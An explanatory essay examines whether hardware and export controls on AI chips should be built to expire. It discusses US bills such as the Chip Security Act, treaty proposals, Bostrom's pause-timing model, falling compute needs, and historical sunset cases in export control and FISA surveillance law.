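# Should controls on AI chips be designed to end?

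## What does it mean for a control on AI chips to be temporary?

AI chips are specialised processors that developers use in large numbers to train and run artificial intelligence systems. Governments already restrict who may buy the most powerful ones, and some lawmakers and researchers want controls that stay with a chip after its sale. They disagree about whether such controls should be designed to end. Some argue that the danger from AI will last, so it is more honest to create a permanent power accountable to courts, legislatures or treaty partners than to set an end date nobody expects to hold. Others argue that states, firms and chip owners will accept a control only if they can see a believable way out of it.

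### Why chips, and what a control on them does

Chips are one of the easier parts of AI for a government to control. They are physical objects that have to cross borders, leading developers need tens of thousands of them at once, and few firms can design them or build the machines that print them. Programs and trained models are harder to control because anyone can copy them in minutes. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced chips since 2022, chiefly to keep them from China, but some still get through. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), a post for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

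A ban at the border doesn't affect chips that have already crossed it, which is why there is interest in hardware-enabled mechanisms. These are features in or beside a chip that verify or enforce a rule about its location or use. Proposals vary widely in how they would affect the chip's owner.

Location verification is a modest control because it gives only a chip's rough position and leaves the chip running. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip sends back a reply signed with a secret key. Nothing travels faster than light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be. If the round trip takes *t* seconds and *c* is the speed of light, the chip is within *ct*/2 of the server. A reply in 10 milliseconds puts it within 1,500 kilometres, which is enough for a server in Singapore to show that the chip is not in mainland China. An owner can delay the reply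 to make the chip look farther away than it is, but can't make it look closer as long as the key stays inside the chip.

Under the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG) proposal, manufacturers would seal an AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, called the guarantee processor. This processor would check the chip's work against a set of rules and could block work that broke them. One rule might cap the computation that a chip contributes to a single training run. Authorised parties could update the rules later, and a designer could set them to expire unless somebody renewed them.

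### Authority, rule and capability

Someone who calls a chip control temporary may mean that the legal authority, the rule or the technical capability will end. The authority is the power that a statute or treaty gives to an official or body. The rule is what they require under that power, for instance that exporters of a certain class of chip confirm its location every month. The capability is the key, firmware, server or sealed enclosure that makes the checking possible. These can end separately because different people end them. A legislature repeals the authority and an agency withdraws the rule, but the capability lasts until somebody removes or breaks it or the chip leaves service.

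If Congress passed a location-check law with a five-year limit and then let it lapse, the Commerce Department, which runs most US export controls, could no longer demand readings under that law. But a chip that a Malaysian data centre bought in the fourth year would still have its key and firmware, and would still respond to any server the manufacturer had paired it with.

The ability to track chips can arise without a statute. Nvidia, the leading American seller of AI chips, said at the end of November 2026 that it would require "neocloud" providers outside the United States (firms that rent out AI computing) to run a tool called Fleet Intelligence. According to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*, the tool confirms which Nvidia chips a provider holds and where they are, so that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control arm, can audit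 them. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reported that the tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre processors. Because the requirement comes from the company, an expiry clause in an act of Congress would not by itself end it.

An agreed way out of a control is an off-ramp. There are four main kinds:

- A date. The law or power ends on a set day unless somebody renews it. Lawyers call such a provision a sunset clause.
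- A condition. The control ends when some event happens, such as the delivery of a report or a finding that the risk has fallen. Its length then depends on who controls the event.
- A review. Somebody must look at the control again at set times. A review ends nothing by itself, and it counts as an off-ramp only if the reviewer has the power to stop the control and a duty to ask whether to.
- A right of withdrawal. One party may leave on notice, while the control continues for those who stay.

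An end date also needs a default for what happens if nobody acts. When an ordinary statute lapses, the people it regulated no longer have to follow it. Engineers could build a chip that does the reverse and falls back to restricted use when its permission runs out. Both would count as expiry, so a control that expires could leave the chip's owner either free of restrictions or subject to them.

### The Chip Security Act

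The Chip Security Act, the bill that has come closest to putting location checks into US law, shows why a single label such as "temporary" is not enough to describe a control. Its fullest recent text is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, offered on 28 June 2026 as an addition to the annual defence bill.

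Under that amendment, the Commerce Secretary would have one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on data-centre AI chips that go to, or move within, a foreign country. The mechanism must allow reliable verification of whether anyone has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern", meaning a country under a US arms embargo or any other the Secretary names. The options include location verification by timed reply, periodic on-site audits, attestations by a US-headquartered operator that all its chips are accounted for, and any other method the Secretary finds good enough. Chips inside the United States are exempt.

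Commerce therefore has a good deal of discretion. Laiba Rehman, who disclaims legal training, complains in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that on-site inspection is only one of about four options, and that "periodic" audits give an owner time to move chips before the auditors arrive. Rehman quotes the version a House committee passed in March, which applied the requirement "to the maximum extent practicable". The June amendment instead ties the requirement to whatever Commerce recommends in a report to Congress, due 210 days after enactment. The strength of the rule could thus vary a great deal without any change in the authority behind it.

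The requirement has no end date, and neither does the Secretary's power to keep a record of the location and current user of each exported chip. The duty to reassess does end. Within two years of enactment, and then yearly for three years, the Secretary must study what "enhancements" would improve the mechanisms and report to Congress. That makes four assessments, the last due five years after enactment. The Secretary may impose an enhancement only within two years of completing an assessment, so if the last one is completed on time, this particular power to tighten the rules expires about seven years after enactment.

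Those assessments would not be off-ramps while they lasted either, because their purpose is to find improvements. They must cover costs, effects on chip performance and industry feedback, any of which might give reasons to loosen the rules, but the amendment does not order anyone to ask whether the requirement is still worth keeping.

The closest provision to an exit is a waiver, which is conditional on three findings. After consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy, the Secretary may waive any requirement on finding that the mechanisms unduly burden US competitiveness, that they are inconsistent with national security interests, and that other export-control powers have not dealt with the spread of foreign chips outside the scheme. Congress must get 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis. A yearly assessment of how foreign chips compete with American ones, which also has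 no end date, would supply some of the evidence. The US government controls the whole process. Neither a data centre in Malaysia nor the Malaysian state has a right to withdraw or a procedure for requesting release, so they can avoid the requirements only by not buying the chips.

People often cite one clause of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* as reassurance. It provides that nothing in the section "may be construed to direct the Secretary to" require mechanisms that could hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A kill switch disables a chip remotely, and geofencing stops it working outside a permitted area. On its plain wording, the clause keeps the section from directing the Secretary to require these features but does not forbid the Secretary from requiring them, and a neighbouring clause leaves the Secretary's other enforcement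 powers intact. The bill has still changed direction since its first version. As Huizenga introduced it in May 2025, it required the Secretary to study ways to modify the functionality of illicitly acquired chips. The June amendment drops that item and keeps only a general one on preventing unauthorised use.

The amendment likewise does not direct the Secretary to mandate location checks that need physical changes to hardware. If Commerce does not require such changes, the checks would run in software or firmware, and a manufacturer could in principle remove them with an update, which would be easier than removing a sealed enclosure.

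The bill also requires Commerce to recommend, in its reports to Congress, any loosening of export controls that chips with these mechanisms would make possible. A buyer country might then accept a location check with no end date in return for looser restrictions elsewhere on its access to chips. The amendment carries over export control's exemption from much of the ordinary process for making and challenging federal rules.

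In early December 2026 the Chip Security Act was close to becoming law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved a version by 42 votes to 0 in March. In July the bill was added to the Senate's defence bill along with two others: the AI OVERWATCH Act, on chip exports, and the MATCH Act, which would press US allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China. As of 11 November the administration had discussed the measures with lawmakers but not endorsed them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, then gave the last approval the three bills needed to enter the final defence package. Maggie Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that the bills had changed little, according to people familiar with the talks, and that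 congressional leaders might release the final text within days. Both chambers still had to pass the defence package, as Congress has done every year for half a century. The June amendment has no end date, and the law probably won't have one either, but the final text has not yet been released.

### Two bills with a number of months attached

The AI OVERWATCH Act and the SAFE Chips Act both control chip sales and add nothing to the chips themselves. Press accounts give a time period for each act, and both periods are easy to misread.

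The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), as introduced in April, would require a licence for every export of an advanced AI chip to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and any other country the State Department designates. Before approving a licence, the Commerce Department would have to send Congress certifications, including one that the buyer will not support its country's military or intelligence services, and then wait at least 30 days. Under a section headed "Temporary prohibition", Commerce must refuse all such licences until 14 days after it submits an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy" to Congress. The prohibition would therefore end when a condition is met, but the bill sets no deadline for the strategy, so the prohibition could last a month or several years. The Commerce Secretary, whose department issues the licences, is also responsible for delivering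 the strategy.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), in the version that Representative Mast of Florida offered, has a separate provision for the most powerful chips. Commerce must deny every licence for these "restricted" chips, and the denial has no expiry. From 24 months after the strategy arrives, however, Commerce may change the technical thresholds that define which chips count as restricted, with a committee vote and notice to Congress.

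The meaning of the Senate's 18 months is less clear. The Office of Senator Jim Banks, in *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), announced that the bill affirms the existing ban on the most advanced chips "and extends it for 18 months". A news item that the same office reposted as *Tech* (2026) describes this as a cut from two years, and Eastland writes of a block on sales for "at least 18 months". The two years match the 24-month freeze in the House text. If the Senate only shortened that freeze, Commerce gets its discretion back after 18 months, and the ban continues until Commerce uses it. If the Senate wrote an end date for the ban itself, the ban ends automatically after 18 months. "At least" fits the first reading better, but only the final text will settle the question.

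The U.S. Senate's *SAFE Chips Act of 2025* (2025), which Senator Pete Ricketts and five colleagues introduced that December, would require Commerce to deny any licence to send advanced data-centre chips to a foreign adversary country, or to a firm headquartered in one, wherever that firm operates. This requirement has no end date. TechInformed, a technology news site, described the bill as one that would lock in current export controls for 30 months, but that period only limits when Commerce may change the definition of an advanced chip. After 30 months, Commerce may change it if a review committee approves by majority vote and the department briefs Congress at least 30 days beforehand. Commerce might then raise the thresholds so far that the ban covered almost nothing, or it might leave them alone for decades. A chipmaker therefore could not count on sales to China resuming after 30 months.

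## How long will the risk last, and how long will chips remain a way to control it?

People who argue for permanent control of AI usually start by claiming that the danger is permanent. Writers on catastrophic risk distinguish two kinds of danger, which call for controls of different lengths. State risk builds up as long as the world stays in some condition, as the risk of nuclear war does while countries keep nuclear weapons. Transition risk comes from going through a change and ends when the change is complete. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder 2021) traces the distinction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who called transition risk "step risk", and to Toby Ord, who gave it its present name.

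If AI is mainly a state risk, a control has to last about as long as the technology does. If it is mainly a transition risk, a control has to last only through the dangerous period, after which it imposes costs for little benefit.

### Why the danger might last

Governments can seize chips and close laboratories, but they can't make people forget how to train a model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. They estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, that about 70,000 people attend the top conferences, and that millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge.

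New developers also keep catching up. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused together but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, it would probably hold for a couple of years, until the next closest country reached the same point. A pause by today's leading countries would therefore only delay the danger.

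Defences may not catch up either. Scher and colleagues expect AI to help people create some weapons that are cheap to use and very hard to defend against, possibly including biological weapons. Even where defenders would eventually win, they may lose at first. For example, capable attackers might arrive before engineers finish securing every power grid and hospital network. Once somebody has trained a dangerous model, limits on training are no longer enough, because others can run it. Governments would then also have to control the use of chips for running models, which is more invasive.

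None of this shows that the danger will last forever. Scher and colleagues want a halt until researchers can safely build superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks), which they think might take decades. A few people go further. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites a proposal by the physicist Anthony Aguirre never to develop certain levels of capability. So most of those who call the risk durable hold that nobody knows when it will end. That is a good reason not to set an end date for the controls, but a weaker reason to rule out ending them.

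### Why it might pass

On the opposing view, the worst danger comes while AI is advancing faster than people can adapt to it. During that time, researchers would learn how to make AI systems reliably do what their developers intend (alignment), and societies would patch their software, prepare for pandemics and adjust their labour markets. Safe and powerful AI could then help with defence. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) expects that an aligned superintelligence could counter new bioweapons and help states avoid war. He also summarises a 2020 economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which humanity is passing through a "time of perils": people can already make weapons that might end civilisation, but are still too poor to spend much on protecting themselves. In that model, faster growth can raise the long-run chance of survival by shortening the dangerous phase,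 even if it raises near-term risk.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has made the best-known argument for chip controls during a limited period of risk. In a January 2026 essay, he wrote that China is several years behind the United States in producing frontier chips in quantity, and that the "critical period" for building very powerful AI probably falls within those years. SiliconANGLE (2026) quoted his conclusion that it makes no sense to give China's AI industry "a giant boost" during that period. Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes* reported that he described the present as the technology's "adolescence", which humanity has to get through unscathed. Keeping the controls after the critical period would require a different argument.

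The two views differ mainly on whether it is enough to get through the dangerous period once. If the first developers to reach superintelligence make it safe and use it to protect everyone else, later developers matter less. But the danger recurs if each new capability reaches careless or hostile people before defenders are ready. Nobody has good evidence on this yet, because the systems in question don't exist.

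### How long the proposals would last

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted the laboratories to use the pause to agree on shared safety protocols. *AISN 65 Measuring Automation and Superintelligence*, an issue of an AI safety newsletter, describes the letter as a call for a specific policy "on a clear time frame".

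Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, replied in *Time* magazine that a six-month pause was far too short. He wanted a worldwide moratorium on large training runs and government tracking of every AI chip sold, with no end date for either. He also wanted a limit on the computation used in training, which governments would lower over the years because improving algorithms would make any fixed limit too loose.

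By October 2025 the Future of Life Institute had moved from proposing a fixed period to proposing conditions. Its Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before there is" broad scientific consensus that it will be done "safely and controllably", along with "strong public buy-in". Under these conditions, the prohibition could end next year or never. The one-sentence statement does not specify who would judge whether a consensus exists or how much public support counts as strong. A copy on the institute's website showed 71,390 signatures.

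MIRI's draft treaty is much more specific. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. An operation is one basic arithmetic step, and total operations are the usual measure of the computation, or compute, used to train a model. The ban's limit is low enough to rule out training a model like DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025 that Scher and colleagues estimate took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. States would also have to move any cluster larger than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

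The treaty would have no end date. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, could amend it by consensus, and all parties would meet every three years to review how it was working. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the restrictions, including years of success in alignment research, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious AI project under global monitoring.

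Under the draft treaty, a state could withdraw on 12 months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests. Before leaving, it would have to hand over its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment or permanently disable them. After leaving, it could still face Protective Actions, ranging from cyber sabotage to military strikes, if credible evidence showed that it was trying to build superintelligence. A state could therefore leave the treaty's procedures behind, but it would lose the AI hardware it might have withdrawn in order to use. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these terms go beyond what they find in earlier treaties. They chose them because one country's departure could set off a race.

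Finke proposes a middle course, a five-year limit on training compute during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing it. If the parties had not agreed on those conditions by the end, they could extend the limit by two years or let it lapse. Finke doesn't think an end date alone would work well, because developers who expected the limit to lapse could spend the five years preparing to speed up afterwards.

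Scher and colleagues concede that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they worry that it would not be enough. They argue that a treaty built to last can end early if leaders come to think a shorter halt is acceptable. But it can end early only if the people in charge are willing to end it.

### Bostrom's case for a short pause

In a working paper, Bostrom tries to calculate how long it is worth delaying superintelligence. He considers only the interests of people alive today, who will all die eventually without it and might live far longer with it. He compares launching it to risky surgery for a fatal condition, where waiting for a better surgeon can make sense but waiting too long is deadly.

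In his basic model, a person has a yearly chance of dying *m₀*, which he sets at 1 in 40. After a successful launch it falls to *m₁*, or 1 in 1,400, about the rate for healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries. The chance that a launch kills everyone starts at *p₀* and shrinks at a continuous rate *r* as safety research proceeds. The wait that gives people the longest expected life is then

*t** = (1/*r*) × ln[ *p₀*(*m₀* + *r*) / (*m₀* − *m₁*) ],

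or no wait at all if the formula gives a negative number.

Suppose a launch today would carry a 50% risk of killing everyone. If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, the best wait under the formula is a little over nine years. If it removes 90% a year, the best wait is about 20 months, because most of the gain comes quickly. If it removes only 0.1% a year, the best choice is to launch at once, because people would keep dying of other causes while the risk barely fell. Long waits make sense only when the risk is high and safety work proceeds at a moderate pace.

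Bostrom adds that researchers probably make their fastest progress on safety once they have the finished system to study. Under that assumption, the best plan is often to move quickly until AI matches human abilities in all areas, then pause for months or a few years before deploying it widely.

These results depend heavily on counting only existing people. Bostrom notes that his earlier work, which counted all possible future generations, found that even very long delays can be worthwhile if they lower the risk of extinction. Someone who gives future people much weight therefore has little reason to accept that a pause should be short. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom writes that the analysis does not on its own support any particular policy.

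His worry about pauses that outlast their purpose doesn't depend on the model. Among the many ways he lists that a pause could go wrong, one is that governments present it as a brief moratorium, but it becomes a permanent ban in practice, or they keep extending it without ever making it formally permanent. He suggests two ways this could happen. People may treat each launch date as a swimmer treats cold water, deciding "not today" every time. Or the people with influence over the decision may always be fairly young and healthy, so that waiting some decades suits them, and by the time those decades have passed, a new group with the same preference has replaced them.

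Bostrom thinks competition would usually prevent a pause from becoming permanent. If a company uses its technical lead for extra safety work, its pause ends when a rival catches up. A government moratorium can last much longer, and a tightly enforced international ban carries the greatest risk of becoming permanent because AI development could not continue anywhere. MIRI's proposed treaty would deliberately prevent competition, so Bostrom and MIRI agree that a global ban would stop development everywhere but disagree about whether that is good. Bostrom calls the swimmer's mechanism theoretical and offers no historical case of it, so it is unclear how often real governments behave this way.

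### What falling compute needs do to a threshold

Bostrom's list also includes the opposite failure, in which a pause lasts until people can run dangerous AI on consumer hardware and nobody can govern it.

Controlling chips is a way to control AI because training a leading model takes so many of them. But researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computation, a trend known as algorithmic progress. Suppose a rule covers training runs above 10²⁶ operations because that is what it now takes to reach some dangerous capability. If the requirement falls threefold each year, after five years it will be about 4 × 10²³ operations, or roughly 1/240 of the threshold. If it falls sixfold each year, it will be about 1.3 × 10²², or roughly 1/8,000 of the threshold. In either case the rule would still be in force, but a developer could reach the capability with a run too small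 for the rule to cover.

An H100 chip running at about half its peak speed on low-precision arithmetic does roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes 10,000 chips almost four months, and a government can find that kind of project. A run of 4 × 10²³ takes 100 chips about seven weeks, and one of 1.3 × 10²² takes 16 chips just over nine days.

It is uncertain how fast the compute needed for a given level of performance is falling. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a central estimate from earlier research that it halves every 8.4 months, with a range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is about a 2.7-fold fall each year, with a range of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold. Scher and colleagues use threefold. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates roughly 3.5-fold from the length of the tasks that AI models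 can complete, but its calculation rests partly on just two families of models, and it cautions about how far the result generalises.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Source of the rate | Operations needed after five years, starting from 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | Tadepalli, slow end | about 5.5 × 10²⁴ |
| 2.7-fold | Tadepalli, central | about 7 × 10²³ |
| 3-fold | Scher and colleagues | about 4 × 10²³ |
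| 3.5-fold | *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | about 2 × 10²³ |
| 6.3-fold | Tadepalli, fast end | about 1 × 10²² |

The agreement around threefold is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of these figures share a source. Scher and colleagues take theirs from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, whose estimate *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives as 2.83-fold a year. Tadepalli writes that estimates of this rate differ by an order of magnitude across sources. Comparing models directly doesn't settle the rate either. Among models trained with similar amounts of compute, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds yearly capability gains of 0.1 to 1.6 units on its scale, with a median of about 0.4.

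The rate might also change once a control takes effect. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* offers evidence that many measured efficiency gains came more from the growth of training runs, which have increased about 4.1-fold a year, than from the passage of time. If so, a worldwide cap on compute would also slow algorithmic progress, and a threshold would last longer than the table suggests. A rule that only checked where chips were would not have this effect, because developers in permitted countries could keep scaling up.

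AI itself could push the other way by speeding up the research. Tadepalli models AI research with a fixed number of chips and human researchers to test whether software improvements alone could make progress self-sustaining. The central estimate is that each doubling of research effort yields 1.07 doublings of efficiency, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52. Gains stop shrinking at one. Progress becomes self-sustaining in 49% of the simulations. The model leaves out the compute researchers need for experiments and training, so it may overstate what they could do under a real cap. Still, a regulator could not safely assume that the yearly fall will stay at today's rate.

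A limit on chips can still delay new capabilities. If compute for the largest training runs grows 4.1-fold a year and efficiency 2.83-fold, effective compute grows about 11.6-fold a year. If the size of training runs were frozen, effective compute would grow only 2.83-fold a year. A capability that was five years away would then take nearly twelve, provided that the two sources of growth substitute for each other and that the freeze does not change the rate of efficiency gains. Finke also observes that a cap on compute would not pause AI development, because algorithms and data would keep improving. A chip limit therefore suits a plan that needs several years to finish something else, such as meeting Finke's conditions for relaxing the limit.

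### Keeping a chip rule useful for longer

Regulators could lower the threshold as compute needs fall, as Yudkowsky proposed, though not on chips whose rules could only loosen. Each reduction would extend the controls to more people who are doing nothing dangerous. MIRI's limit for an unmonitored cluster is 16 chips. Scher and colleagues write that the cluster size worth monitoring falls threefold a year along with compute needs, so the equivalent limit would be about five chips after one year, about two after two years and less than one after three. If the trend continued, they write, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try.

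Scher and colleagues would restrict the research itself. States would prohibit work that makes AI more capable or cheaper to train, monitor researchers in neighbouring fields, interview people who used to do such work and protect whistleblowers. They compare this with American controls on nuclear secrets, which date from 1946 and remain in force. They also point out, citing Ho and colleagues, that a single invention, the transformer architecture behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. Even with these restrictions, a similar leap could undermine the treaty with little warning. They also doubt that the treaty would survive if another approach to AI succeeded with far less computation. The draft therefore makes the chip controls depend on a much broader power over scientists, and a government that rejects that power can't expect the chip controls to last as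 long as the treaty does.

A control meant to preserve one country's lead over another loses its value more slowly. More efficient algorithms help the leader as well as the follower, so the country with more chips can keep training better models even after the previous best model takes little compute to train. Amodei's case for export controls is of this kind, and it holds as long as compute matters at the frontier and the other side is short of it. Amodei expects China's shortage to last several years. But a lead does not stop others from eventually reaching a capability that is dangerous in anyone's hands.

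Finke sees one way around the difficulty, which is to restrict AI systems based on what they can do, such as copy themselves or carry out cyberattacks on their own. Such a limit would track the danger directly and might never need relaxing. Finke calls this an unsolved problem because nobody yet has a definition of capability that developers could not game. Operations and chips are easier to count, but they measure the danger only indirectly, and their relationship to it changes every year.

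A lasting risk therefore does not by itself justify a lasting chip rule. Anyone who wants to require location checks for the next 30 years has to show that AI will still be dangerous then and that building or using dangerous AI will still take many specialised chips. Even at the slow end of Tadepalli's range, the compute needed for a given capability would fall more than 300-fold in ten years, so a run that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 30. A lasting risk is a better argument for lasting legal authority over AI, which officials could use to replace chip rules when they stop working.

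## How often do temporary controls end?

Bostrom offered no historical case of a pause that governments kept extending until it was permanent. Temporary laws are the closest thing to a test of his worry, because thousands of them have already reached their end dates. The most relevant example is US export control law, which had an end date for most of its history and is the legal basis for today's limits on chip sales.

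### Export control

The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021) traces the modern system to 1940, when Congress let the president control exports of military equipment. Congress added civilian goods in 1942. After the war, it declared a general policy of ending emergency controls, but it kept extending the export controls, each time with a fixed end date. It did so at first because much of Europe and East Asia was in ruins, and Congress feared that foreign demand for American goods would push up prices at home.

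The Export Control Act of 1949 gave the controls a Cold War purpose. Congress scheduled the act to lapse in 1951, then renewed it, mostly unchanged, for almost twenty years. The Congressional Research Service lists seven extensions between 1951 and 1965. A looser law, the Export Administration Act, replaced it in 1969.

Congress then began to miss its own deadlines. When the 1969 Act lapsed in 1976, President Gerald Ford kept the controls in place under the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917. Congress later renewed the 1969 Act and then replaced it with the Export Administration Act of 1979, which lapsed several times in the 1980s and 1990s. Each time, the president invoked the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets a president regulate foreign commerce after declaring a national emergency.

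The longest gap began in 1994. Export control then ran on emergency powers until 2018, nearly 24 years, apart from a ten-month revival of the 1979 Act that ended in August 2001. Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls*, a law firm's briefing, describes how presidents made the required renewals of the emergency by annual notice. Presidents therefore decided each year whether to keep their own emergency powers.

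Congress ended this arrangement with the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which has no expiry date. The 2018 law repealed most of the 1979 Act, according to the US Code on govinfo, but kept three sections on violations of multilateral controls and on missile, chemical and biological weapons. A transition clause covers the rules, orders and licences issued under the old Act.

The controls outlasted both their original purpose and every end date that Congress gave them. They began as a wartime measure and were then used in turn to curb inflation, to counter the Soviet bloc, and to slow the spread of weapons of mass destruction. They now serve mainly to hold back China. The 2000 revival was meant to increase the penalties for violations, which suggests that enforcement was weaker under the emergency powers used during lapses. But an exporter who needed a licence before a lapse still needed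 one after it.

The controls largely remained, but their content changed. The 1969 Act required the government to tell exporters why it had refused a licence, and to report to Congress when it restricted goods that buyers could get elsewhere. In 1977 Congress stopped treating a country's Communist status as decisive. Expiry dates gave Congress regular occasions for such changes, though the Congressional Research Service attributes the changes mostly to better relations with Moscow and to complaints that American firms were losing sales to European and Japanese rivals.

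A chip rule could likewise outlast its end date if the government can impose the same requirement under another law. If a law requiring location checks lapsed, for example, the Commerce Department might still be able to require them as a condition of export under the 2018 Act or IEEPA.

### Section 215

Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act is a clearer case of a surveillance power that ended. Congress passed the act in 2001, weeks after the September 11 attacks. Section 215 let investigators ask the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which hears such requests in secret, to order a company to hand over "any tangible thing" relevant to a foreign intelligence or terrorism investigation. Before then, the court could order records only from common carriers (such as airlines), hotels and similar lodging, storage facilities, and vehicle rental firms, and investigators needed specific facts suggesting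 that the person concerned was a foreign power or its agent.

Congress set section 215 to expire at the end of 2005. Liu (2021), in *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions*, cites eight extensions, ranging from about five weeks to about four and a half years. In 2013 the press revealed that the National Security Agency had been using the section to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, and the next renewal was contested. The section lapsed on 1 June 2015. Congress restored it a day later with new limits, including a ban on orders defined only by a broad area or the name of a phone company.

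Section 215 of the Patriot Act lapsed again on 15 March 2020. The House had already voted to renew it with changes, and in May the Senate passed its own version. The House asked for talks to reconcile the two, but the bill went no further. Majorities in both chambers had voted to keep some form of the power, and it ended because they couldn't agree on which form. By then the phone records programme had lost much of its appeal. The NSA had deleted three years of records in 2018 after finding that it had received data it had no authority to collect, and the House bill would have closed the programme.

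The lapse substantially narrowed the FBI's powers. The law reverted to its October 2001 wording, which restored the limit to four types of business and the stricter standard of evidence. In a letter to two senators, the Department of Justice (2020) confirmed that the FBI had not used the expired powers for any investigation begun after the deadline, and had not substituted the president's own constitutional powers. The department complained of "critical gaps" in its options.

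Some of the power survived, however, because a grandfather clause kept the old rules for investigations begun before the deadline and offences committed before it. The department acknowledged using this exception in a limited number of cases. A long-running investigation could therefore rely on section 215 for years after it expired. The FBI could also use grand jury subpoenas, national security letters (demands for records that the bureau issues itself) or ordinary court orders where the law allowed. The department wanted the powers back, so it had reason to stress in its letter what it had lost, but its account is specific and describes a lapse that took effect for new cases. As of March 2021, when Liu was writing, Congress had not restored the power.

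### Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), a larger surveillance power, reached its expiry date in 2026. It lets intelligence agencies require American communications companies to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), a report on the community-run news site anoni.net. They also collect the messages of Americans who communicate with those targets, and the FBI can search these without a warrant.

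Congress created section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 2008 with an automatic repeal date. Every reauthorisation set a new date, and Congress generally amended the law at the same time, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act*. The 2024 renewal extended the section to 20 April 2026.

That spring, a five-year extension failed in the House. Congress then extended the deadline by ten days, as Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Extends Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Deadline* (2026) reported, and later moved it to 12 June. The House passed a longer renewal on 29 April by 235 to 191, in a bill that also barred the Federal Reserve from issuing a digital currency, but on 5 June the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking it up, according to *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section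 702?* in the newsletter Banner and Backbone.

The main dispute over extending Section 702 was whether the FBI should need a warrant to search for Americans' messages. Democrats also refused to support an extension until Trump withdrew his choice of Bill Pulte, a housing official with no known national security experience, as acting director of national intelligence. A last temporary extension failed in the House by 198 to 218, according to WSOC-TV's *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire*. Section 702 lapsed on 12 June, for the first time since its passage, as EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026) had predicted the day before.

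Collection continued under the surveillance court's existing approval. The court approves the programme for up to a year at a time, and lawmakers have said that it last did so in March 2026. Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) quotes the transition clause, under which any order or directive already in force "shall continue in effect" until it expires. Companies must still comply and are legally protected when they do. In WBAA's *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (2026), Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center, which campaigns for tighter limits on surveillance, said that a company that refused would risk a fine of $250,000 a day.

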